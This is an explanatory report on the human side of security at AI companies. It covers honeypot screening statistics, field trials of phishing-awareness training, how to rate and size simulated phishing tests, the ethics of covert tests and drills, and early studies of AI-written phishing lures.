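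As a rough calculation, suppose a company uses these signs as a checklist and investigates anyone whose new relationship shows at least two of them. Suppose also that 1,000 employees begin a relationship this year, that exactly one of the new partners is a honeypot, and that each sign appears in 20% of innocent relationships and 70% of honeypots, independently of the others.

The chance that an innocent relationship shows at least two of the four is 1 − 0.8^4 − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8^3, or about 18%. The company would investigate about 181 innocent couples and have a 92% chance of catching the one honeypot. Only about one investigation in 200 would find a honeypot. If honeypots were ten times as common, about 95% of the people investigated would still be innocent.

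Requiring all four signs would reduce the false alarms to about two, but it would also lower the chance of catching the honeypot to 24%. If 1% of innocent partners and 70% of honeypots ask for restricted information or access to a work account, reporting only those requests would work better. It would produce about ten false alarms and have a 70% chance of catching the honeypot.

All these inputs are invented, and the number of false alarms under the last rule depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of innocent partners make such requests. If 5% did, there would be 50 false alarms. The rule would also miss a patient agent who wants only introductions for the first two years. Still, an employee can answer "did she ask to use my work laptop?" much more reliably than "is this moving unusually fast?"

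O'Neill warns that by the time a security professional raises concerns, the target may be too emotionally invested to listen. This is a reason to teach people about these requests before they meet anyone, as OpenAI has reportedly begun to do with briefings on honeypots. The FBI gave Nvidia's leaders at least two briefings on Chinese espionage, but it is unclear whether Jensen Huang attended or whether the briefings mentioned Alice Huang.

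### Does this training encourage discrimination?

Training about honeypots can easily teach staff to suspect women and foreigners, especially Chinese women. Mulvenon described who sent his LinkedIn requests but not what they asked for. Many AI researchers were born in China, and many others have Chinese partners or relatives. If their colleagues learn to see those ties as a threat, these researchers may lose projects or promotions for reasons nobody will state openly.

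In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. The department denied bias but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of it. People who expect such suspicion are less likely to report a strange approach to a security team, and foreign intelligence services may well approach them through family or a shared language.

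A partner's nationality is weak evidence of a honeypot, even though officials name China and Russia as the main threats. In the example above, suppose the honeypot is certain to come from one particular country, and 10% of the innocent partners come from there too. Knowing that a partner comes from that country raises the chance of a honeypot from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. The company would suspect roughly a hundred innocent people to find one agent, and the foreign service could defeat the rule by sending someone from another country.

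Staff trained to watch for attractive foreign women would have missed the approaches in both Cold War cases. The agent who courted Gast was a German man, and the photographs of Vassall showed him with other men.

It is better to teach staff to watch for certain requests and for pressure to keep secrets, whoever the other person is. They should report a partner who asks for unpublished results, wants to use a work device or presses them to hide work conversations from their employer. They should not have to report a partner's nationality, though people with a security clearance may have separate duties to the government. At the Nvidia hearing, Huang told Senator John Kennedy that he had seen no red flag in a Chinese woman 20 years younger than him buying billions of dollars' worth of his chips. The problem is clearer if her age, sex and nationality are left out. A chief executive was sleeping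 with a major customer and had not told his company, which would be a problem wherever she came from.

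## Does awareness training stop people falling for phishing?

Awareness training, at least in the forms most employers use, makes people slightly less likely to fall for phishing. In the most careful field trial, trained employees failed simulated phishing tests 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Other trials found no clear benefit, and in one the trained employees did worse. Most of the studies with much better results either tested what people know or had no untrained group for comparison.

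Researchers can study phishing on a scale that is impossible with fake recruiters or honeypots, because an employer can send its staff thousands of harmless phishing messages and count the clicks. Companies usually train staff against phishing in two ways. In annual training, employees watch videos and take a quiz. In embedded training, an employee who fails a simulated phishing test immediately sees a page about the mistake.

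### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment at UC San Diego Health, which sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in 2023. The organisation randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent each person about one email a month for eight months, using a set of ten lures. Employees failed if they clicked the link. Those in the control group then saw only an error page, while those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had just clicked.

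If each lure counts equally, the control group failed 13.76% of the time and the trained groups 12.04%. The groups were large enough that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only one fewer click for nearly every 60 phishing emails sent to trained staff. No type of training page was consistently the best.

These averages include people who never clicked and so never saw a training page. Including them dilutes the effect, but it reflects how embedded training works in practice. Only 9.7% of employees failed in the first month, so about nine in ten got no training from that exercise. By the eighth month, 56% had failed at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails, so passing a few tests doesn't show that someone needs no training.

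All the employees also had to take an annual security course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues compared people by how long ago they had finished it. Those who had taken the course within the past month failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This rules out a large benefit that wears off during the year, but not a lasting benefit that everyone shared, since people who remember the course for years would fail at the same rate however long ago they took it.

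### Trials with worse results

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT for 15 months. The company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw an optional training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password.

The half with training did worse. They clicked 3,593 times, on roughly 6.1% of emails, while the other half clicked 3,087 times, on roughly 5.2%. The trained half also took 27% more dangerous actions (2,730 against 2,155). The difference was clearest among people who failed repeatedly. With training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 without it. Any effect of the training page should appear in this group, because people saw the page only after failing once.

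The result applies to one optional page at one company, and the later trial at UC San Diego Health found a small benefit from similar pages. The result is still good evidence against assuming that training is harmless.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) then tried to find out which part of embedded training has an effect. A company in Switzerland sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. In this study, employees failed if they entered login details on the fake site. After a failure, some saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning, with their manager copied in, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group received nothing.

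Among people who failed at least one test, 7.9% of the control group failed all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw only the training page and 1.5% of those who received only a warning with no lessons in it. These percentages represent about ten, one and two people, so the finding rests on very few employees. Training made no clear difference to how often people clicked. The training page did no better than the warning, and Lain and colleagues conclude that people benefited from the reminder, not from the content.

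That conclusion is plausible but not proven, because the warning also carried a threat. Three other changes made little difference. Sending the training the next day worked about as well as showing it immediately. A box of chocolates for reporting a test did not measurably increase reporting or reduce failures. Compulsory training did not help people who had failed twice, though the group that Lain and colleagues examined included only about 20 such people.

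Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The training came before the simulated phishing email, so it was not limited to people who fell for one. About half the employees watched videos and took a quiz, and nearly all the rest also did interactive exercises in spotting phishing. A control group of 462 had no training until after the test. Each person then received one simulated email within three months.

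The trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and the control group 9.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the title is stronger than the data justify. The control group had only 462 people, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.1 points fewer clicks among trained employees to 3.5 points more. An improvement of 1.7 points, like the one at UC San Diego Health, is within that range. The trial is more informative about the interactive exercises, since each trained group had about 6,000 people. Those who did the exercises clicked 10.4% of the time, compared with 10.6% for those who only watched the videos and took the quiz.

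### The case for training

The early research was much more encouraging. In 2007 Kumaraguru and others proposed embedded training on the theory that people learn best by doing and getting immediate feedback. In the laboratory studies that Ho and colleagues review, volunteers played an employee handling email. Those who were trained got better at recognising phishing and remembered what they had learned for at least several days. People can learn to spot phishing when they set aside time for it.

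Some studies of real organisations also favour training. In 2017 Siadati and others analysed eight months of tests at a company with 19,000 employees and estimated that embedded training helped people resist persuasive lures. The company had not randomly assigned the training, so the estimate relies on a statistical model. Kweon and others found that, among 7,089 South Korean organisations, those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. This finding is valuable because it concerns real incidents instead of tests, but organisations that invest in training may well also have better filters and larger security teams.

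The broadest summary is *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 69 studies of security training of all kinds. It reports effects as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What the studies measured | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
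|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Knowledge, attitudes and similar | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

Training therefore has a large effect on knowledge and attitudes, and a smaller, uncertain one on behaviour. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that "we have become extremely good at changing these precursors to behaviour," but not at changing the behaviour itself. Prümmer and colleagues say current training is clearly unable to change behaviour. That claim is too strong, because their interval for the effect on behaviour includes a large benefit as well as zero.

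The meta-analysis's average effect on behaviour, *d* = 0.36, would be well worth having in phishing training, because it would cut a failure rate of 10% to about 5.5%. This estimate uses a standard conversion for yes-or-no outcomes, *d* = ln(OR) × √3/π, where OR is the ratio of the odds of an outcome in two groups. At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues found that trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of failing, after adjusting for differences between lures and months. That corresponds to a *d* of only about 0.055, less than a sixth of the meta-analysis's average.

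The pooled studies are also somewhat dated. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, the researchers last updated their search in August 2023. That was too early to include the UC San Diego Health results, the six-week Swiss trial or the trial at the financial technology firm.

### Why before-and-after figures look so good

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best recent results. Over 12 months, 20 European companies under the same owner sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

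Vendors publish similar figures. KnowBe4, which sells security training, reports an average failure rate of 4.1% at organisations with continuing training, and Tóth and colleagues use this figure as their benchmark. Lain and colleagues objected in 2021 that vendors claimed improvements without publishing results from controlled experiments. The same vendor often supplies both the training and the lures used to test whether it works.

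Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of a drop in the failure rate comes from training. The most obvious alternative explanation is that the later lures were easier to spot. At UC San Diego Health, the untrained control group fell for 31.0% of emails about holiday policy but only 3.4% of emails about a login problem. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the login email in December could report that its failure rate had fallen by almost 90%, even if nobody had learned anything. A control group solves this problem because it receives the same lures.

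Changes in the workforce can also affect the failure rate. At the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, new employees made up less than 10% of staff during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, so the failure rate would fall whenever hiring slowed. The rate was lowest, at 2.8%, in August, when many employees were on holiday and ignored their email.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, and they credit the immediate feedback. But failing is rare, so most people who fail once would not fail again anyway. Suppose nobody learns, and every employee receives ten emails and has a 5.1% chance of failing each one, the average in this study. The chance of failing exactly once is 10 × 0.051 × 0.949^9, or about 32%, and the chance of failing at least once is 1 − 0.949^10, or about 41%. So 78% of those who failed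 would fail only once, even without training.

The compulsory course may still have helped. The drop was large, and the companies did not let people skip the material, whereas the embedded training at UC San Diego Health did. But Tóth and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so they could not show how much of the drop the course had caused.

The lack of a control group can also make training look worse than it is. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Everyone who clicked was sent to a training page. These people clicked on the next email 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not clicked. People who click once often click a lot, so this gap doesn't prove that the training backfired. When Hydari and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between people and for their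 past behaviour, the gap shrank from about 11 points to between 1.4 and 7.1.

### Why does training have so little effect?

#### People barely look at it

At UC San Diego Health, more than half of visits to the training pages ended within 10 seconds, and people completed the training on only 24% of visits. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate, because people completed the training about as often on later visits (24%) as on their first (23%). By contrast, volunteers in one early laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training.

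Lain and colleagues' interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests, suggest some better reasons. Most of those who remembered the training page had closed it because they were busy or had already realized the email was a test. The few who read it said they already knew the advice.

The results so far don't show that compulsory training works much better, as it should if inattention were the whole explanation. The annual course at UC San Diego Health and the courses at the financial technology firm were all compulsory. Requiring people to finish a course doesn't make them think about it weeks later, when they are working through a full inbox.

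#### Does interactive training work better?

The most hopeful result from UC San Diego Health is that people who completed an interactive training page had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than people who received interactive pages but never completed one. Completing a static page brought no such benefit, and each additional static page a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing.

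However, these employees chose whether to finish the training, and careful people may be more likely both to finish it and to avoid phishing. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because careful people should then also have done better after completing static pages. Their argument is partly convincing, but interactive pages took more effort to finish because employees had to answer every question. Only 15.6% completed the general interactive page, compared with 32.6% for the general static one, so those who finished the interactive page may have been unusually careful.

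At the financial technology firm, employees were randomly assigned to the interactive exercises, which made almost no difference. Random assignment makes this the better test, although employees did the exercises before the simulated attack rather than straight after a mistake.

The design of the page may matter in other ways. Hydari and colleagues found that when the page explained the emotional trick or mental shortcut behind the email and urged people to report such messages, those who had clicked were hardly more likely than others to click next time. But each page was paired with a particular phishing email, so the emails may have caused part of the difference.

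#### Do people forget?

People do forget what they learn about phishing. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people did better on security quizzes after training and then lost the gain after four or five months, or in one case after one month. But forgetting can't explain why people at UC San Diego Health who had taken the annual course within the past 30 days did no better than the rest. The course seems to have given them little protection in the first place.

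Alertness may fade faster than knowledge. The six-week Swiss trial left at least two weeks between emails and found fewer repeat failures. UC San Diego Health sent its emails about a month apart and found a small benefit, while the 15-month study averaged nearly two months between emails and found none. These results would fit a reminder effect that wears off within weeks. This is only a hypothesis, because the trials also differed in their staff, lures and definitions of failure, but a company could easily test it by varying the interval between emails.

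#### Knowledge, attention and overconfidence

Many people who fall for phishing already know the rules. A lesson about suspicious links does little for someone who isn't looking out for them when the email arrives. Lain and colleagues interviewed one employee who had clicked on all three links and explained, "That's just my way of working." Others described getting through piles of email as fast as they could.

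The effect of putting warnings on emails supports this explanation. In the 15-month study, a third of the employees saw a short warning above each simulated email, a third saw a detailed one, and a third saw none. Those without a warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short warning and 1,289 for the detailed one. The warnings probably worked better than training because people saw them while deciding what to do. The study may overstate their effect, since the company put them only on its own test emails and employees could have learned to recognise a test.

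Training may also make people overconfident. After the 15-month study, Lain and colleagues surveyed employees about the training page. Of those who remembered it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some of the employees interviewed later had mistaken a test for a real attack that the IT department had blocked, which gave them a reason to be less careful next time.

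This false confidence could explain why training did harm in the 15-month study, but the evidence is weak. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited to the survey completed it, and nobody tested whether those who felt safe later clicked more. Similar pages did not increase failures at UC San Diego Health, so embedded training doesn't always cause false confidence.

#### Can anyone spot the best lures?

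Some phishing emails look so much like ordinary work that people have little to notice. At UC San Diego Health, training made almost no difference to the holiday-policy lure: 31.0% of the control group fell for it, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% across the trained groups. Training helped much more with one of the login lures, where the failure rate fell from 3.4% to about 1.1%. It also lowered the failure rate for an email about the dress code from 30.0% to about 27%, so it can help against some strong lures.

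In Rozema and Davis's trial, the pattern seemed to be reversed, with training protecting people from the hardest emails but making them slightly more likely to click on easy ones. They call this non-significant, although the *p*-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 462 untrained people spread over three levels of difficulty, the pattern could easily disappear in a larger trial. So the idea that training fails because phishing emails are too convincing fits some results but not others.

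### What an improvement of 1.7 points is worth

Suppose training lowers the failure rate from 10% to 8.3%. This slightly overstates the benefit of training, because the control group at UC San Diego Health started above 10% and so had more room to improve. The formula from the earlier shared code repository example, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives the chance that at least one of *n* targets fails.

| Failure rate | At least one of 10 targets fails | At least one of 50 targets fails | Expected failures among 50 |
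|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 5 |
| 8.3% | 58% | 98.7% | about 4 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 0.5 |

The calculation assumes that all targets are equally likely to fail and each decides independently. Warnings between colleagues would lower these chances. Differences in susceptibility raise them a little, because a few very susceptible targets are enough to let the attacker in.

If the attacker needs only one login, the improvement barely helps against fifty targets and is modest against ten. To cut the risk for ten targets to about 10%, a company would need a failure rate of 1%, and no controlled trial has shown that training can achieve that except against the weakest lures. The last column, which is more favourable, applies when every stolen account causes separate damage, as when criminals empty individual wallets. Preventing one failure in six then meaningfully reduces the damage.

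An hour of training for 3,000 employees also takes 3,000 working hours, whether or not it changes what anyone does. Ho and colleagues suggest that a limited budget may be better spent on technical defences, such as hardware security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site.

### Do these results apply to AI engineers?

No published trial has tested phishing training on an AI company's staff. Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to software companies, and Ho and colleagues note that their data come from a single healthcare organisation.

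Technical experience protects engineers less than one might expect. In the 15-month study, employees who used computers all day in IT and office jobs did not fail significantly less often than those who rarely used one. Staff who used one specialised program, such as a shop's sales system, failed most often. Among the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, the most successful lure was a fake notification from Jira, a program that software teams use to track their work. It fooled 36% of the people who received it. That was probably fewer than 100 people, but engineers click on messages like this dozens of times a week.

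The reasons people gave for failing should apply fairly well to AI staff. AI engineers are also busy and get many automated messages with links. They are likely to close a page of basic security advice too, perhaps faster than other people would.

The size of the benefit is much harder to generalize to AI staff, because the attacks are different. The trials used emails written for a whole workforce and mostly counted clicks or submitted passwords. The attackers who impersonated AI policy insiders put no link in their first email, and those who deceived the maintainer of Axios spent about two weeks winning his trust. An employee could pass every test in these trials and still fall for either approach.

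Targeted attacks might give a trained person less to notice, in which case the benefit would be even smaller than 1.7 points. Or training could help more, because an engineer who gets one strange invitation a month has more time to think about it than a nurse with a full inbox. The MITRE trial gives the second possibility a little support, since reporting increased after practice.

An AI company will struggle to measure whether training works using its own simulated phishing. With one email per person, it would need about 4,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 8.3%. That is more staff than most AI companies have. Sending each person several emails would reduce the number needed, but not enough for a company of a few hundred people. If such a company's failure rate halves between spring and autumn, the most likely explanation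 is that the autumn email was easier to recognize as phishing.

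## What do simulated attacks measure, and what harm can they do?

A simulated phishing test mostly measures how convincing the lure was. Ho and colleagues report that average failure rates in a trial at UC San Diego Health ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy, a difference much larger than the effect of the training. Results varied widely even between similar subjects, as another email about staff benefits had a failure rate of only 7.6%. Two of the trial's researchers, Dameff and Mirian (2025), conclude in their slides, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, that whoever controls the lures controls the failure rate.

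The failure rate also depends on what counts as failure. When NIST sent 5,024 of its staff a fake warning about their security tokens, 8.7% clicked the link but only 2.1% entered data. Some people who enter data have not been fooled. McKerchar's *Phake phishing*, a defence of simulations from the security company Sophos, mentions testers' anecdotes about employees who typed insults to the attacker into the login form. Software that scans links can also register clicks that nobody made.

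The failure rate also leaves out the effect of the mail filter, because employers usually set the filter to let their tests through. At UC San Diego Health, this setting was wrong for one group in each of two months, and the filter quarantined nearly all of that group's test emails. The failure rate alone clearly overstates how often such emails would succeed, though a careful attacker would try harder to get past the filter.

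### Rating a lure with the NIST Phish Scale

The NIST Phish Scale rates how hard a phishing email is to recognise, so that a company can judge whether a failure rate is high for that email. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to use it.

First, the rater counts the email's cues, the features that might give it away or tempt someone to click. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, disguised links, deadlines and missing contact details. Each instance is counted separately, so five spelling mistakes count as five cues.

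Next, the rater scores how well the email's story fits the recipients' work, which the guide calls premise alignment. Each of five elements gets 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points. The rater adds the first four and subtracts the fifth, which reflects training or warnings the recipients have had. A total of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The two results together give the difficulty:

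| Number of cues | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose an AI company writes a test email from "Compute Scheduling". It greets an engineer by name and says her team will lose some of its chips on Monday unless she confirms its running jobs by five o'clock today. The email has eight cues, which is rated as "few": the sender's name hides an outside address, the domain resembles the company's, the link text conceals where the link goes, there is no logo, there is no named signer, and the message sets a deadline, makes a threat and imitates a work process.

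| Element | Sent to research engineers | Sent to the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a workplace process | 6 | 4 |
| Is relevant to the recipients' work | 8 | 4 |
| Fits current events (a chip shortage) | 4 | 4 |
| Makes people worry about not clicking | 6 | 4 |
| Earlier training or warnings (subtracted) | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 (strong) | 12 (medium) |

The email is rated very difficult for both audiences. But a second rater might decide that the sender also poses as a colleague, which would be a ninth cue. The same email would then be rated only moderately difficult for the whole company.

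#### Does the scale predict failures?

*A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) reports early results from applying the scale to seven phishing tests at NIST. The three lures rated very difficult fooled between 20.5% and 49.3% of recipients, and the other four fooled between 8.7% and 11.6%. The ratings fit these failure rates well, but the researchers already knew the rates when they chose the boundaries between few, some and many cues, so a good fit was likely.

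The largest later test is the trial at the financial technology firm, where Rozema and Davis found failure rates of 7.0% for easy lures, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked, so it is a poor predictor of whether any one person will click, but it is still useful to know that the average rate roughly doubled from easy to hard lures.

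The study's difficulty labels don't follow NIST's scale. Emails about an undelivered message, a restricted phone and a performance review each had 16 cues and strong alignment. NIST's table would make all three moderately difficult, but the study labelled them easy, medium and hard respectively. The results are therefore better evidence for the judgement of the firm's security staff than for the scale.

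In *How to Scale a Phish*, Dawkins and Jacobs (2023) asked five people who run phishing tests to try the NIST Phish Scale. Ratings matched expectations for audiences under 5,000, but in one larger organisation a "very difficult" email fooled only 3.4% of recipients. Two of the five found it hard to score premise alignment. The scale can show that December's lure was much easier to spot than January's, but it can't be used to correct the failure rate for the difference. A company that wants to compare two dates could send lure A to a random half of its staff and lure B to the rest, then swap the lures in the next test.

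### How many people does a test need?

Suppose a company wants to know whether a course lowers its failure rate from 10% to 8%. It gives the course to a random half of its staff and then sends everyone the same lure. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

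*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve for 5% significance and 80% power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.08, *n* is about 3,200, so the two groups need about 6,400 people in total. A company with 800 staff could put 400 in each group. It could reliably detect a fall from 10% to about 4.8%, but would probably miss a smaller fall.

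A phishing test can give misleading results even with a few thousand participants. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) covers about 4,000 employees of a financial technology firm. Those who had done interactive exercises reported phishing 37% more often than those with no training, a statistically significant difference. This was apparently an earlier stage of the trial with 12,511 people, in which the two groups' reporting rates were 9.9% and 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

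At a small company, a percentage may represent very few people. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 26% of participants, or 20 people, clicked. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 17% to 37%, so a 20% click rate in the next test would not show that anyone had improved.

### Harm to employees and to trust

The best-known harms come from cruel lures. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent employees a phishing test that promised a $650 holiday bonus. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz sent a test email about an invented case of Ebola on campus. Both organisations apologised, but the Santa Cruz test had also given people a reason to doubt the university's next real health warning.

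The main argument for testing such lures is that attackers use them. McKerchar accepts this but thinks the loss of trust outweighs any benefit, and advises against pretexts about financial hardship or job security. The financial technology firm excluded family emergencies for similar reasons. Tests lose little by leaving these subjects out, since an email as ordinary as the one about holiday policy can fool so many people.

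Punishing people who fail repeatedly does a different kind of damage. A rule that punished staff after three failures would have applied to 9.8% of the staff at UC San Diego Health within eight months, more than 1,900 people. Hydari and colleagues found that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees, which may include job pressure. A recruiter who opens strangers' files all day will probably fail more often than a researcher who ignores her email. Extra technical protection would help the recruiter more than a reprimand would.

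The results for warnings in the six-week Swiss trial slightly support threatening employees, but the trial couldn't show whether threatened employees would hide a real mistake. Hiding one would harm the company far more than a failed test, because the attacker would keep the stolen account longer.

Covert tests can discourage useful behaviour. At the small company, nine people asked IT support whether the email was real. Support told them about the exercise and asked them not to tell colleagues, though in a real attack the company would want them to warn everyone.

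Ho and colleagues cite interview studies in which employees said simulated attacks kept them alert and let them practise, though the interviewees were volunteers. Other studies found stress and fatigue among employees. UC San Diego Health told staff that it ran tests and promised that the results would not affect their employment. But after a given test, it informed only the people who saw a training page that they had been tested, so people in the control group who clicked may never have learned why they got an error message.

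### Should companies announce their tests?

Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) argues that companies should replace covert tests with announced drills. Google still has to run covert tests under rules such as FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. The paper compares covert tests to early fire tests, which sometimes surprised a building's occupants and were more likely to injure them than to improve their chances in a fire. Survival improved when buildings got wider doors, fire barriers and lighted exit signs.

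Google says simulated attacks generate thousands of needless reports for its security team and make employees feel tricked. Matt Linton, a Google security manager, wrote that the exercises were making colleagues "hate us for no benefit", according to Slashdot's *Google*. Some tests also require a company to switch off its phishing defences, and a real attacker could take advantage if someone forgets to restore them afterwards.

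In Google's proposed drill, recipients get an email that is openly labelled as a phishing drill. It includes an explanation of what a real phishing email might request, a link to advice and a request to report the drill email. Everyone practises using the report button, and nobody can fail by being deceived because the email is labelled.

The drill can't show whether people would notice a phishing email that wasn't labelled as one. This weakness perhaps matters less for Google than for most companies, since Google says its technical defences have kept password phishing from being a serious worry for nearly a decade.

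McKerchar would keep covert tests but judge them by how many people report the email and how fast. Sophos has run such tests since 2019 and does not reprimand anyone who clicks. People who click and people who report get the same follow-up email except for the subject line. McKerchar also sees the reports as a chance for the security team to practice tracing the email and removing it from other inboxes. Google's "needless" reports are useful in this way only if the team has planned for them.

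No trial in this debate compares announced drills with covert tests, so companies must use judgement to choose between them. An AI company of a few hundred people loses little by choosing drills, because its covert tests would be too small to show whether training works. A covert test makes more sense when the company wants to check a specific procedure, such as how the help desk resets accounts.

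### Simulations by phone and in person

A company can also simulate approaches by phone or in person, but these tests are more intrusive and need stricter rules. The law varies by country, so the company should get legal advice first. In Germany, for example, it may need the agreement of the works council, which represents employees. The rules below are a cautious starting point.

| | Phone call to the help desk | Fake recruiter | Staged conference contact |
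|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Staff know that test calls happen; the employee whom the caller impersonates agrees in writing | Volunteers only, who know which months the test covers | Volunteers only, with the organiser's permission |
| Legal limits | California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call | LinkedIn's rules ban fake profiles; using a real company's name needs its permission | Secretly recording a conversation is illegal in many places |
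| What to record | Which identity checks the worker made | Whether the volunteer reported the approach or opened the test on a work laptop | Whether the contact obtained an invented figure |
| Telling people afterwards | By phone within the hour | Individually, as soon as the exchange ends | In private, the same evening |

The help-desk call is the easiest to justify because it tests a work procedure during working hours. The caller should ask the worker to reset a test account, so that a mistake doesn't lock anyone out or expose real data. If the worker skips a check, the company should first ask why the system allowed it. Software that blocks a reset until someone has called the employee back would protect the company even on a busy day.

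A test that uses a fake recruiter can reveal which employees want to leave. An outside firm should therefore run the test, delete the conversations and give the employer only totals. The MITRE trial did not tell volunteers in advance when the test would run. Telling them is fairer, although it may make them more alert than usual.

For the conference test, the company can give each volunteer an invented training figure to protect, so that a volunteer who fails reveals nothing real. The contact should write notes afterwards instead of recording, and leave out anything said by bystanders, who haven't agreed to take part. A company should never simulate a honeypot, because an employee can't freely consent to a false romance arranged by an employer, and the deception could do lasting harm.

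### Better measures than the failure rate

The time until the first report is more useful because the security team can start work as soon as one person reports the email. Rozema and Davis examined 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports. For nine of them, someone reported the email before anyone clicked. In those cases, the first report typically came about half an hour before the first click, which leaves little time to remove the email from other inboxes unless software does it automatically.

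This measure depends on how many people receive the email. In that trial, 9.6% of recipients reported it. If people act independently, the chance that at least one of 50 recipients reports is over 99%, but it falls to 64% with ten recipients and 9.6% with one. A fast first report in a company-wide test is therefore a poor guide to attacks on a few people, such as the SugarGh0st emails. A better measure for those attacks is the share of people who report after they have clicked or replied, since they may be the only people who know about the attack.

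Google would also count the reports after one, four, eight and 24 hours. Like the failure rate, these figures depend on the lure, because people report an obvious fake sooner. The company running the test should also measure how long its security team takes, after the first report, to remove the email from every inbox and disable any stolen session. That time depends much less on the lure, and the company can shorten it without changing how employees read email.

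## How do AI-generated lures change the problem?

AI lets an attacker tailor deception with little effort and keep many conversations going at once. It has not clearly made the best lures more effective. In a large field trial of personalised phishing, a person who spent seven minutes on each email fooled more than twice as large a share of recipients as AI did. But that trial used small models, and in a week-long chat experiment AI did better than people.

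### Better language

Fluent writing alone seems to make phishing little more effective. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to the staff of a German university. Of the two generic emails, the failure rate was 4.1% for a password reset written by a person and 3.7% for a survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The pretexts differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives no sign that AI prose fools more people. Fluency probably helps attackers most when they write the target's language badly, like the groups that used ChatGPT to translate their consultancy offers.

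Nobody knows what share of phishing AI now writes. The best-known figures come from vendors, and they measure different things. KnowBe4, a training company, reported in 2025 that 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed showed some use of AI, a much broader category than emails written entirely by a model. Barracuda, an email security company, and Columbia University researchers estimated that AI wrote 51% of spam in April 2025, but only 14% of emails that impersonate colleagues or business partners to commit fraud. They trained a detector on emails that Barracuda's filters had caught, treating those sent before ChatGPT's release as human-written. Such detectors make mistakes, and the sample excluded emails that got past the filters.

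### Personal tailoring at scale

The usual starting point is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which reports a test of phishing emails on 101 people recruited mainly through university flyers and mailing lists. Participants agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and learned only afterwards that these were phishing tests. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked.

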